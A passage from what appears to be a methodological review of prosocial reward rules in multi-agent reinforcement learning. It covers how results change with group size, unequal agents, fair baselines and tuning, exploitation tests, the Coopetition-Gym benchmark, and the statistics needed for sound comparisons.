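Pᵢ is the discounted sum of agent i's past advantages, and S is the sum of all the agents' current advantages. The algorithm needs to calculate S only once per step, so this part of the computation grows with n rather than with the number of pairs. The agents, or whoever trains them, still need access to everyone's advantages.

### Why a larger group can be a harder dilemma

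Adding agents can change the incentives as well as the computation required. Willis and colleagues trained selfish PPO agents in Commons Harvest, starting with one player and adding others one at a time. Groups of two to four maintained good returns in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven ate all the apples and their returns collapsed.

An agent that eats an apple gets the whole benefit, while the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose that eating the last apple in a patch gives the eater a reward of 1 now but reduces the group's reward from future apples by 3, spread evenly over its members. A selfish agent in a pair would lose 1.5 of its own future reward, so it leaves the apple. In a group of four, it would lose only 0.75, so it eats the apple.

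This account is plausible, but training time may also have contributed. The agents played 9,000 episodes at each group size before another player joined, so the larger groups had trained for longer.

The same example shows that a prosocial rule can become weaker as a group grows. Under reward exchange, an agent that keeps a share s of its reward values eating the apple at s. Its loss from eating is still 3/n, because everyone loses equally. If s is fixed at 0.5, the agent leaves the apple in groups of up to five but eats it in a group of seven, where the loss is only 0.43. Adding the average of the others' rewards to one's own gives the same weights as s = 0.5, apart from scale, so it has the same effect.

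If the designer instead always counts a neighbour's apple half as much as the agent's own, s falls as the group grows, from 0.25 with seven agents to 0.02 with 100. The agent then leaves the apple whatever the group's size. A scaling test that holds s constant may therefore make prosocial learning appear to fail in large groups when the only problem is the value of s.

Researchers also have to decide how to scale resources as they add agents. In Clean Up, Willis and colleagues multiplied the growth rates of both apples and pollution by n/7, where n is the number of players, to keep the incentives similar. Total return then rose steadily with n, largely because there were more apples to eat, so the increase isn't evidence that larger groups cooperate better.

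### Returns with two to twelve agents

Some studies use "scalability" to describe a single test in a larger game. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) moves from a simple setting to a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three apple trees, where its learned incentives beat PPO on the standard reward. This checks that the method still works in a harder game. But the new game also limits regrowth more severely and lets trees disappear for good, so the test can't isolate the effect of the number of agents.

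*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) provides some curves, though it mainly examines whether agents can be prosocial without seeing each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies that prediction to what it sees happening to others. The researchers compared these agents with ordinary PPO agents and with agents that receive everyone's true rewards. They retuned the settings at each group size, then trained each type of agent on eight new seeds.

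These are the total returns in Clean Up, with the poorest agent's return in brackets. Under the benevolent rules, each agent values the average outcome of the other agents.

| Rule | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 373 (48) | 248 (5) | 313 (5) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,010 (0) | 1,530 (0) | 2,609 (0) |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 768 (173) | 1,286 (83) | 1,953 (34) |
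| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 820 (216) | 964 (96) | 345 (11) |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 664 (160) | 1,353 (252) | 1,006 (100) |

With true rewards, the benevolent rule's return per agent rises from 337 to 373 as the group grows, while PPO's falls from 124 to 45. The benevolent rule's return therefore goes from less than three times PPO's to more than eight times. But the benefits are very unequal. In the group of seven, five agents earn between 401 and 568 each and the other two earn nothing.

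This rule worked best with a weight on others' outcomes of 0.01 with three agents and 0.03 with seven. The best weight tripled as the number of co-players tripled from two to six, as the apple example suggests it would for a rule that uses an average. The exact match may be luck, since there was only a limited set of weights to choose from.

Inequity aversion with true rewards shows the opposite pattern. With seven agents, its return of 345 ± 296 is indistinguishable from PPO's 313 ± 193. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but say they haven't isolated the cause. Their explanation doesn't fit Clean Up well, because the settings selected there penalise agents only for being ahead. The comparison between rules is also a little uneven, since the researchers chose some settings for total return and others for Nash welfare, a geometric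 mean that rewards equal division.

Their simplest game, Escape Room, covers the widest range of group sizes. At least half the agents must pull a lever at once, each losing 1 point, to open a door that gives 10 points to every agent standing at it. With five agents, the best total is 17, when three pull and two leave. PPO agents never learn to pull reliably, since pulling only benefits others. At every group size from 2 to 12, the best rule with true rewards and the best with estimated rewards both reached the maximum.

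Individual rules were much less dependable. The benevolent rule with estimated rewards achieved these shares of the maximum:

| Agents | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum | 100% | 69% | 93% | 82% | 69% | 0% |

In this version, the estimates affect the policy update directly, not the reward. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the update averages over all the other agents, so the effect of any one agent's action on it shrinks as the group grows. Of the 16 versions with estimated rewards, seven came within 10% of the maximum with two agents, but only two did with seven or more agents. A curve of the best version at each group size doesn't show this drop, and anyone who adds agents may have to search again for a good one.

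In Commons Harvest, the benevolent rule's advantage over PPO reverses when the number of agents increases from seven to nine. With seven agents, the benevolent rule with true rewards had a total return of 657, about three times PPO's 211. With nine agents, its return was −2,268 and that of the inequity-averse rule with true rewards was −12,818. The returns of all but one of the other prosocial rules also collapsed. The exception was a version of SVO, which had done no better than PPO with seven agents.

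Such low returns are possible because hitting another agent with a beam in this game subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. A total of −2,268 equals about 44 hits per episode with no apples eaten. With seven agents, the inequity-averse rule averaged −1,935 ± 4,576, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the loss, and the same may be true with nine. The share of runs that end below zero would be a better measure of how often groups collapse than the average.

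Language-model agents may scale differently because they can persuade each other. *You Only Align Once* (2026) tests teams that mix members trained to cooperate with unmodified ones in the Red-Black Game, a negotiation exercise similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams of five needed two trained members (40%) before cooperation spread. In larger teams, 20% were enough for 98–100% cooperation, which is two members in a team of 10 and three in a team of 15.

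The paper's explanation is that every message reaches the whole team and that persuaded agents repeat the argument. By contrast, a single prosocial agent had little influence in the fully connected five-player Stag Hunt, where agents could not talk. A control suggests that the content of the training matters. Teams made up entirely of models trained on general reasoning cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 25% for unmodified models and 96% for models trained to cooperate. But two scenarios with at most 15 agents are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that a fixed minority is enough as the population grows. Selfish arguments could also spread through the agents' messages.

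### Unequal agents

One objection to Berg's proposal was that prosocial behaviour depends on roughly equal power. No published experiment seems to test this by giving agents with a prosocial rule very different amounts of computing power. The closest work makes agents unequal in other ways.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give agents different abilities or rewards in otherwise familiar social dilemmas. They illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 2 has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens:

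| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose player 1 cooperates and player 2 is inequity-averse, with weight α on being behind and β on being ahead. Without the extra five years, player 2 would get −1 by cooperating and −3β by defecting, so it would cooperate if β were above 1/3. With the extra years, player 2 is behind whichever it chooses. It gets −6 − 5α by cooperating and −5 − 2α by defecting, so it gains 1 + 3α by defecting, and inequity aversion now strengthens its incentive to defect.

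Demir and colleagues correct this by scoring each agent's outcome within its own range, from 0 for its worst to 1 for its best. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both players, while a lone defector scores 1 and the other player 0, so player 2 is ahead when it alone defects. They also weight the social term more heavily for agents that affect the environment more. In their unequal games, cooperation emerged faster with these changes than with standard inequity aversion or SVO.

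In longer games, an agent's reward range isn't known in advance, so the algorithm uses the agent's lowest and highest smoothed rewards so far. This could be misleading, because an agent that has just eaten its first apple is at the top of its own range even if a stronger neighbour has already eaten fifty.

Mohamed and colleagues tried a milder inequality in Clean Up, where two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. Under every rule, these two agents ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the reward. The agents didn't learn to give more apples to those that valued them most under any of the rules.

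Agents with unequal rewards may still have equal power, since a poorer agent may be just as able to punish a richer one. Power was more clearly unequal in the Harvest experiment where only one of twelve agents had a time-out beam and used it to keep the others out of its territory, but all of those agents were selfish.

The objection about power is probably stronger against some rules than others. Reciprocity and opponent shaping depend on what a partner can do in return, so a strong agent may have no reason to cooperate with one that can neither repay nor punish it. A fixed weight on the partner's reward gives the strong agent a reason to help even then.

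Researchers could test prosocial learning between unequal agents by giving one agent in each pair a much larger network or many more learning updates. They could then apply the prosocial rule to both agents, only the stronger, only the weaker, or neither. The main score would be the weaker agent's return. A weak agent may get a low return simply because it plays badly, so pairs of equally small networks would serve as a control.

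## Controls and statistics for a fair comparison

A comparison needs both individual-reward and common-reward baselines, because a prosocial rule can beat the first and still do worse than the second. In Harvest: Open, Guo and colleagues' SVO agents with a 90-degree target did nearly four times as well as agents with individual reward, but about 40% worse than agents with a common reward.

### A neutral selfish baseline

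SVO agents with a 0-degree target are a poor selfish baseline, because they are mildly competitive and in some games do far worse than ordinary learners. In Mushrooms, agents with a 90-degree target get a return of 401, which is 67 times the return of 0-degree agents (6) but only 1.7 times that of ordinary learners trained on individual reward (232).

The figures for SVO and individual reward come from different tables, so we need to check that both tables report the same quantity. A group total and an average per agent, for example, would differ by a factor of five in a five-player game. We can check this in Coins, where a pair that takes only coins of its own colours should have a return equal to its coin count. The 90-degree agents collected about 165 coins of their own colour and had a return of 162. Agents with a common reward collected 164 and had a return of 164. The tables seem to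 use the same scale, at least in Coins.

The results for Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena are less clear. The 90-degree agents gathered slightly more cooperative resources than agents with a common reward (76 compared with 74), but their return was much lower (53 compared with 227). The 90-degree agents may have interacted less often, or the tables may report different quantities for this game.

The 0-degree agents collected about 20 coins of their own colour and 9 of their partner's, while ordinary learners collected about 163 in all, so the 0-degree agents were not simply more ruthless. Negative rewards may partly explain their low counts. When an agent takes its partner's coin, it gets 1 and the partner gets −2, so the reward angle is arctan(−2), or −63 degrees. With a weight of 0.5, the value Guo and colleagues list for Clean Up, the rule subtracts 0.55, and the supposedly selfish agent learns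 from a reward of 0.45 instead of 1. This would discourage stealing, but it doesn't explain why the agents also left most coins of their own colour uncollected.

SVO with its weight set to zero is a fairer baseline than IPPO on individual reward. The two should give the same results, and if they don't, the programs differ in something besides the reward. This could well happen in SocialJax, because in the Clean Up settings that Guo and colleagues list, IPPO's learning rate falls during training while SVO's stays constant.

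### Equal tuning and equal information

A rule with more settings to try is more likely to get a high score by chance. Suppose five versions of a rule all have a true average return of 1,300 in Clean Up, with a standard deviation of 340 across training runs. If researchers train each version five times and report the best of the five averages, they should expect about 1,480. For an ordinary learner with the same true average but only one version, they should expect 1,300.

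Researchers can make the comparison fairer by trying the same number of settings for every algorithm, choosing the best for each, and then training again with new seeds so that luck in the first runs doesn't carry over. The search should include general settings such as the learning rate, because a prosocial reward may be much larger or smaller than the reward the defaults were chosen for.

If researchers tune an ordinary learner for collective return, they may select one that is bad at the game. In the first version of Harvest, agents that acted at random collected more apples than selfish agents that had become good at finding them. Researchers can check the chosen learner by training it alone on the map and seeing whether it harvests efficiently.

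Besides giving the ordinary learner the same observations, researchers can equalise information by reducing how much the prosocial rule needs. Demir and colleagues changed existing fairness rules to use local feedback, so that agents don't have to share information across the whole group. This narrows the gap, but an agent that receives feedback about its neighbours' rewards still has more information than one that receives only its own.

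### All adopters, one adopter, or an exploiter

Even with equal tuning and information, the result depends on who else is in the game. A prosocial rule should face three tests:

- **Full adoption:** every agent uses the rule.
- **Lone adoption:** one agent uses it among ordinary learners.
- **Exploitation:** agents that use the rule meet a partner trained to take advantage of them.

A rule can pass one test and fail another, as adding the partner's payoff to one's own does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

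For lone adoption, the main measure is the adopter's cost:

adopter's cost = adopter's return − return of an ordinary learner in the same seat

The effect on an agent of adopting a prosocial rule is its score minus an ordinary learner's score in the same seat, so a negative number means the agent lost by adopting the rule. In a hypothetical game, seven ordinary learners each score 50. When a prosocial learner replaces the one in seat 1, it scores 40 and the other six score 60 each. The effect on the adopter is 40 − 50 = −10, while the group's total rises from 350 to 400. Comparing the adopter with its neighbours would give −20, which is misleading because half of that gap is the neighbours' gain from its cooperation. The seat must stay the same because one position may be closer to the apples or have a different role.

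SocialJax's Schelling diagrams contain something close to this measure. At their left edge, one can compare the return of a single cooperator among defectors with that of a defector among defectors. But the cooperator learned its policy in a group with a common reward and doesn't keep learning during the test. The difference is therefore the return lost by moving a finished policy into a selfish group. An agent that learned among selfish partners might have found a way to cooperate that gives up less return.

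The measure can also fail when everyone's return is close to zero. In Clean Up, no apples grow until at least three agents cooperate, so a lone cleaner and a lone free-rider both earn nothing, and the measure shows no loss for the adopter. Researchers could add two agents that always clean. An adopter could then get the apples growing by joining them, and the measure would show how much return the adopter gave up by cleaning instead of waiting in the orchard.

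Researchers should also run the test both with the ordinary learners fixed and with them still learning. If they are fixed, the test measures only the adopter's immediate loss. Learners that continue to learn may come to exploit the adopter, or to cooperate with it, as selfish partners often did in the Stag Hunt.

For the exploitation test, researchers can freeze the prosocial agent and train a new agent to maximise its own return against it, as Weis et al. and Piche et al. did with their agents. They should train several exploiters, because one exploiter's failure to find a weakness is poor evidence that none exists. They should also train exploiters against ordinary agents, which may be just as easy to exploit. A few hand-written exploiters would be useful too, because hand-written agents won the Melting Pot Contest.

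### Coopetition-Gym

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) describes a benchmark built to vary the reward while keeping the game the same. "Coopetition" is a business-strategy term for relationships in which firms cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. The benchmark has 20 games for two to six agents, each lasting 40 to 200 steps. At every step, each agent chooses a single number, the share of its resources to invest in cooperation. The games have no maps to explore, so they test how agents handle incentives rather than how they navigate.

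The games come in four groups of five, about interdependence, trust, teamwork and reciprocity. Four of the games model real relationships, such as the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD screens. Pant and Yu compared simulations of these four with historical records and report that the simulations satisfied 82–98% of a checklist. They also used historical records to set the games' parameters, so the scores are weak evidence that the games would predict how other partnerships turn out.

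Researchers can train agents on "private", "cooperative" or "integrated" rewards. A private reward is the agent's own payoff, a cooperative reward is an equal share of a common reward, and an integrated reward is the agent's own payoff plus a weighted sum of the others' payoffs.

In the LCD game, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff, and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's. If Sony earns 10 and Samsung earns 20, Sony learns from an integrated reward of 10 + 0.86 × 20 = 27.2. Integrated rewards don't rule out harm, because Samsung's still rises when it takes 10 for itself, as long as Sony loses less than 10/0.64, or about 15.6.

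Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms on the games under all three rewards. Seven were independent learners, including IPPO and LOLA, and nine used centralised training, including MAPPO and VDN. Pant and Yu used seven seeds and later added three more. They left one algorithm out of the two-player games, where it doesn't apply. By default, agents can observe the weights they would have under the integrated reward, whichever reward they learn from, so they have the same information in all three settings.

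The experiments used the default settings from each algorithm's original paper where possible, with no tuning for any game. This treats the algorithms equally in tuning, but it favors those whose defaults happen to suit these games.

### How the reward changes the ranking

In the game modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner's return was 8.1% higher than that of the best algorithm with centralised training when agents learned from private rewards. It was 1.7% lower with integrated rewards and 3.5% lower with cooperative ones. The leading type differed between private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 games. In 9 of those 11, independent learners led with private rewards and algorithms with centralised training led with integrated rewards, as in the App Store game.

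Researchers who test only one learning algorithm could mistake an effect of combining that algorithm with a particular reward for an effect of the reward alone. The small gaps in Pant and Yu's results need caution, though, because they compare the best of seven algorithms with the best of nine, which gives centralised training more chances of a high score by luck. They also give no confidence intervals for the App Store gaps.

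Another of their measures has a more serious problem. They take the difference between an algorithm's returns under integrated and private rewards, divide it by the return under integrated rewards, and treat the result as the share of the return that comes from including other agents' payoffs. The median share was 24% in the trust games and 60% in the teamwork games.

If the integrated return includes the others' weighted payoffs, as Pant and Yu's description suggests, it can rise without any change in behaviour. With weights of 0.5, two agents that earn 100 each would score 150 each, and a third of the return would seem to come from the prosocial reward. With weights of 1 and n agents earning equal payoffs, that share would be 1 − 1/n, which roughly matches the growth with group size that Pant and Yu report in the teamwork games. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring every agent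 on the game's original payoffs, whatever reward it learned from.

### Checking the calculated reference policies

Seven of the benchmark's reference policies are calculated, such as what selfish agents would do in equilibrium. The benchmark also includes 101 policies that each cooperate at a fixed level, from 0% to 100%, a random policy, and tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat did as well as several of the trained algorithms in the teamwork and reciprocity games, so these simple baselines are worth including.

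The calculated policies need checking too. In the teamwork formula, each of four agents contributes up to 50 units of effort. With a total effort of S, the team produces 25·S^0.7, each agent gets a quarter of this, and every unit of effort costs the agent 1. A selfish agent stops when one more unit would bring it exactly 1:

¼ · 25 · 0.7 · S^(−0.3) = 1

This gives S ≈ 137, or about 34 units per agent. Pant and Yu give the equilibrium as 3.53 units per agent.

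The difference could reverse the interpretation of a result. The paper reports that ISAC, the best independent learner overall, settled at cooperation levels of 35–45% in the teamwork games, and attributes this cooperation to the integrated reward. If these are percentages of the maximum effort, they amount to about 18 to 23 units, which is far more than 3.53 but less than the 34 that selfish agents should contribute. The error may be in the text and not in the software. Either way, users can check a supposed equilibrium by changing one agent's effort and seeing whether its payoff rises.

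ISAC also scored 0.6% to 1.3% above the teamwork games' calculated "upper bound". It could do this because the bound covers only policies that take the same action at every step, and ISAC varied its actions.

### Failed runs

Three related algorithms (MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG) often broke down numerically in the game about Apache, an open-source software project. All 39 runs with integrated rewards and all 39 with cooperative rewards ended with an undefined return, compared with 4 of 39 with private rewards. The software recorded these runs as successful because they had reached the last training step, so Pant and Yu added a measure of how many of a run's recorded returns were valid numbers.

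Marking failed runs in the rankings and leaving them out of the averages is better than hiding them, but it can favour an unreliable rule. Suppose rule A scores 100 in every run, while rule B scores 120 in five runs and fails in another five. Leaving out the failures puts B ahead by 120 to 100, but counting them as zero puts A ahead by 100 to 60. Researchers should report the failure rate and the average return with and without failed runs. A random policy's return is a reasonable score for a failed run.

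These failures look more like a numerical problem than an effect of prosocial rewards. In a follow-up with 135 shorter runs, all three algorithms failed at the first update under every reward, including private, and with learning rates that differed by a factor of 100. Pant and Yu suggest that some of the longer private-reward runs didn't fail because they collected more experience before their first update, but they haven't isolated the cause.

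An ordinary learner can also fail in a way that makes it look cooperative. In a version of the LCD game where agents could also take value from their partner, ISAC learned to take some, while IPPO mostly took nothing. Under the game's formula, taking value gave the agent a net gain, so IPPO was learning poorly rather than showing restraint. In one condition, Pant and Yu varied a setting that encourages IPPO to explore, up to 20 times its default, and IPPO still took nothing in most runs. Comparing a prosocial rule with IPPO in this game would have made the rule look unnecessary.

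### What the exploitation audit covers

Pant and Yu's audit includes 504 tests in which one agent switches abruptly from cooperation to defection. The agent never gained at its partners' expense in these tests. Gradually reducing cooperation near the end of an episode increased the agent's payoff in 6 of the 20 games, but by at most 0.41%.

However, all the agents in the audit followed fixed sequences of actions, so the other part of the audit, which varied how much agents cooperated, gave identical results for every algorithm. These results describe the games' incentives and provide no evidence about whether a trained agent resists exploitation. Testing this would require training an exploiter against the agent.

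The findings come from a preprint by the package's authors, which is inconsistent in places. In one passage, independent learners do best under integrated rewards and centralised training does best under private rewards, the reverse of the App Store figures. Pant and Yu have released the code and training data, but until other researchers use them to check the results, the benchmark's design is more useful than its rankings.

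### Seeds and confidence intervals

Training the same algorithm twice can produce very different agents, because the initial network, the maps and the exploratory actions all depend on chance. A fair comparison therefore needs several independent runs of each algorithm. The standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, and dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in their average.

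In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up tests, agents that counted a neighbour's apple half as much as their own had a return of 1,780 ± 340. Those that counted it three quarters as much had 1,310 ± 410. The ± figures are standard deviations. If each average came from five runs, the standard error of the difference would be

√(340²/5 + 410²/5) ≈ 238

The gap of 470 is about two standard errors. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −80 to 1,020, so chance could explain the gap. With ten runs each and the same standard deviations, the interval would be about 115 to 825.

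Guo and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind these averages, and the Clean Up settings they list for IPPO specify a single seed. If each average comes from one run, the ± figures can only describe variation within that run, for example between episodes. With thirty episodes, the gap would be almost five standard errors, but that would show only that one trained group did better than another, and a new training run might reverse the order. The seven agents in a group don't count as seven runs, because they learned together. SocialJax appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so peer review doesn't guarantee that a paper reports the number of runs.

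Partial exchange's lead over common reward (970 ± 90) is much larger relative to the variation. With five runs each, it would be about five standard errors. So if there was more than one run, it is more likely that partial exchange beats common reward in Clean Up than that a ratio of 0.5 beats 0.75.

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to plan a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 470 with this much variation, they need about 11 runs per rule. To detect half that gap, they need about four times as many.

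### Robust averages and what they can hide

Returns in social dilemmas often have a few extreme values, which can dominate an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If eight runs return 0, 0, 90, 100, 100, 110, 120 and 600, the ordinary mean is 140 and the interquartile mean is 100.

The interquartile mean is a better guide to a typical run, but it ignores the two runs that returned nothing. If the groups in those runs ate all the apples, a quarter of the groups collapsed. Researchers should report the collapse rate separately, because preventing collapse may be the main reason for using a prosocial rule.

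Sometimes runs fall into separate groups and no average is informative. In Pant and Yu's game about a platform and its developers, adding three seeds lowered the average returns of four algorithms by 59% to 93%. Some runs returned about 3,000 and the rest returned 42,000 to 117,000. A test for multiple peaks found evidence of two groups for MATD3 and MADDPG (p = 0.004 and 0.005), but not for M3DDPG (p = 0.35). However, Pant and Yu combined runs with different rewards for this test, which could itself produce separate groups. Plotting every run, with a different colour for each reward, would show whether it did.

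Averages across games can mislead as well. In the teamwork games, ISAC's average return was 1,272,467, compared with 1,138,192 for the best algorithm with centralised training. But ISAC's return was 5,539,736 in the Apache game and below 425,000 in each of the other four, so the Apache game accounted for 87% of its total. Researchers should report each game separately, or put the returns on a common scale before averaging them.

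Bootstrapping is a convenient way to calculate confidence intervals for such averages. A program draws a new sample from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a stratified bootstrap, the program draws separately within each game, so that every new sample includes every game.

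Using 10,000 bootstrap samples, Pant and Yu found that the best independent learner led by 7.7% in the trust games, with an interval of 2.8% to 13.1%. In the reciprocity games it trailed by 2.9%, but the interval ran from 6.8% behind to 1.5% ahead, so they did not conclude which method was better. These intervals reflect variation between runs of the same games, so they don't show whether the result would hold in other trust games. A bootstrap with only a few runs also tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

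### A complete test plan

Suppose researchers want to test inequity aversion in Clean Up and Harvest: Open with seven agents. They would compare four rules:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| IPPO, individual reward | ordinary baseline |
| IPPO, common reward | simplest prosocial baseline |
| IPPO, individual reward, with the others' reward totals as input | control for extra information |
| Inequity aversion | rule under test |

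Every agent would have its own network, because a lone adopter can't share one with selfish learners. Guo and colleagues found almost identical learning curves for IPPO with shared and separate networks, so separate networks should not disadvantage the baselines. All four rules would train for the same number of steps and update their networks equally often.

1. **Tuning (480 runs).** Each rule gets 20 settings per game, with three seeds per setting. The researchers choose the setting with the highest collective return and check that a single agent trained with it can harvest efficiently.
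2. **Full adoption (128 runs).** They train groups of seven with each rule in each game, using 16 new seeds.
3. **Lone adoption (112 runs).** In Harvest, one agent uses a different rule from the other six, which learn from individual reward. The all-ordinary groups from the previous step, with the same seeds, provide the return for the same seat. In Clean Up, two agents that always clean replace two of the ordinary learners, so the researchers also need new runs with an ordinary learner in the adopter's seat.
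4. **Exploitation (384 runs).** They freeze six agents from each group trained for full adoption and train a new selfish agent in the seventh seat. They make three attempts per group and keep the exploiter that earns the most, then measure all the returns over new episodes.

They would score every run on the original game rewards, and report the collective return, the poorest agent's return, and the share of runs in which the group earned less than agents acting at random. They would give any run that breaks down the random agents' return. In the exploitation test, the main score would be the average return of the six frozen agents, compared with what they earned before the exploiter was added.

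Before training, the researchers would specify four main comparisons. In each of the two games, they would compare inequity aversion with common reward and with the information control. Four separate 95% confidence intervals could give at least one false alarm almost 19% of the time, so they would use 98.75% intervals instead. With 16 runs per rule, they would still have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 470 in Clean Up if returns varied as much as in Guo and colleagues' tests.

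If inequity aversion beat ordinary IPPO but only matched the version that sees the others' totals, the extra information would be the likely cause of the improvement. If it beat both but lone adopters had a clearly negative adopter's cost, a designer who controls the whole group could use it, but a self-interested agent would have no reason to adopt it alone. If exploiters also reduced the frozen agents' returns far more than those of ordinary groups, even that designer would have to keep outsiders out or add a way to punish them.
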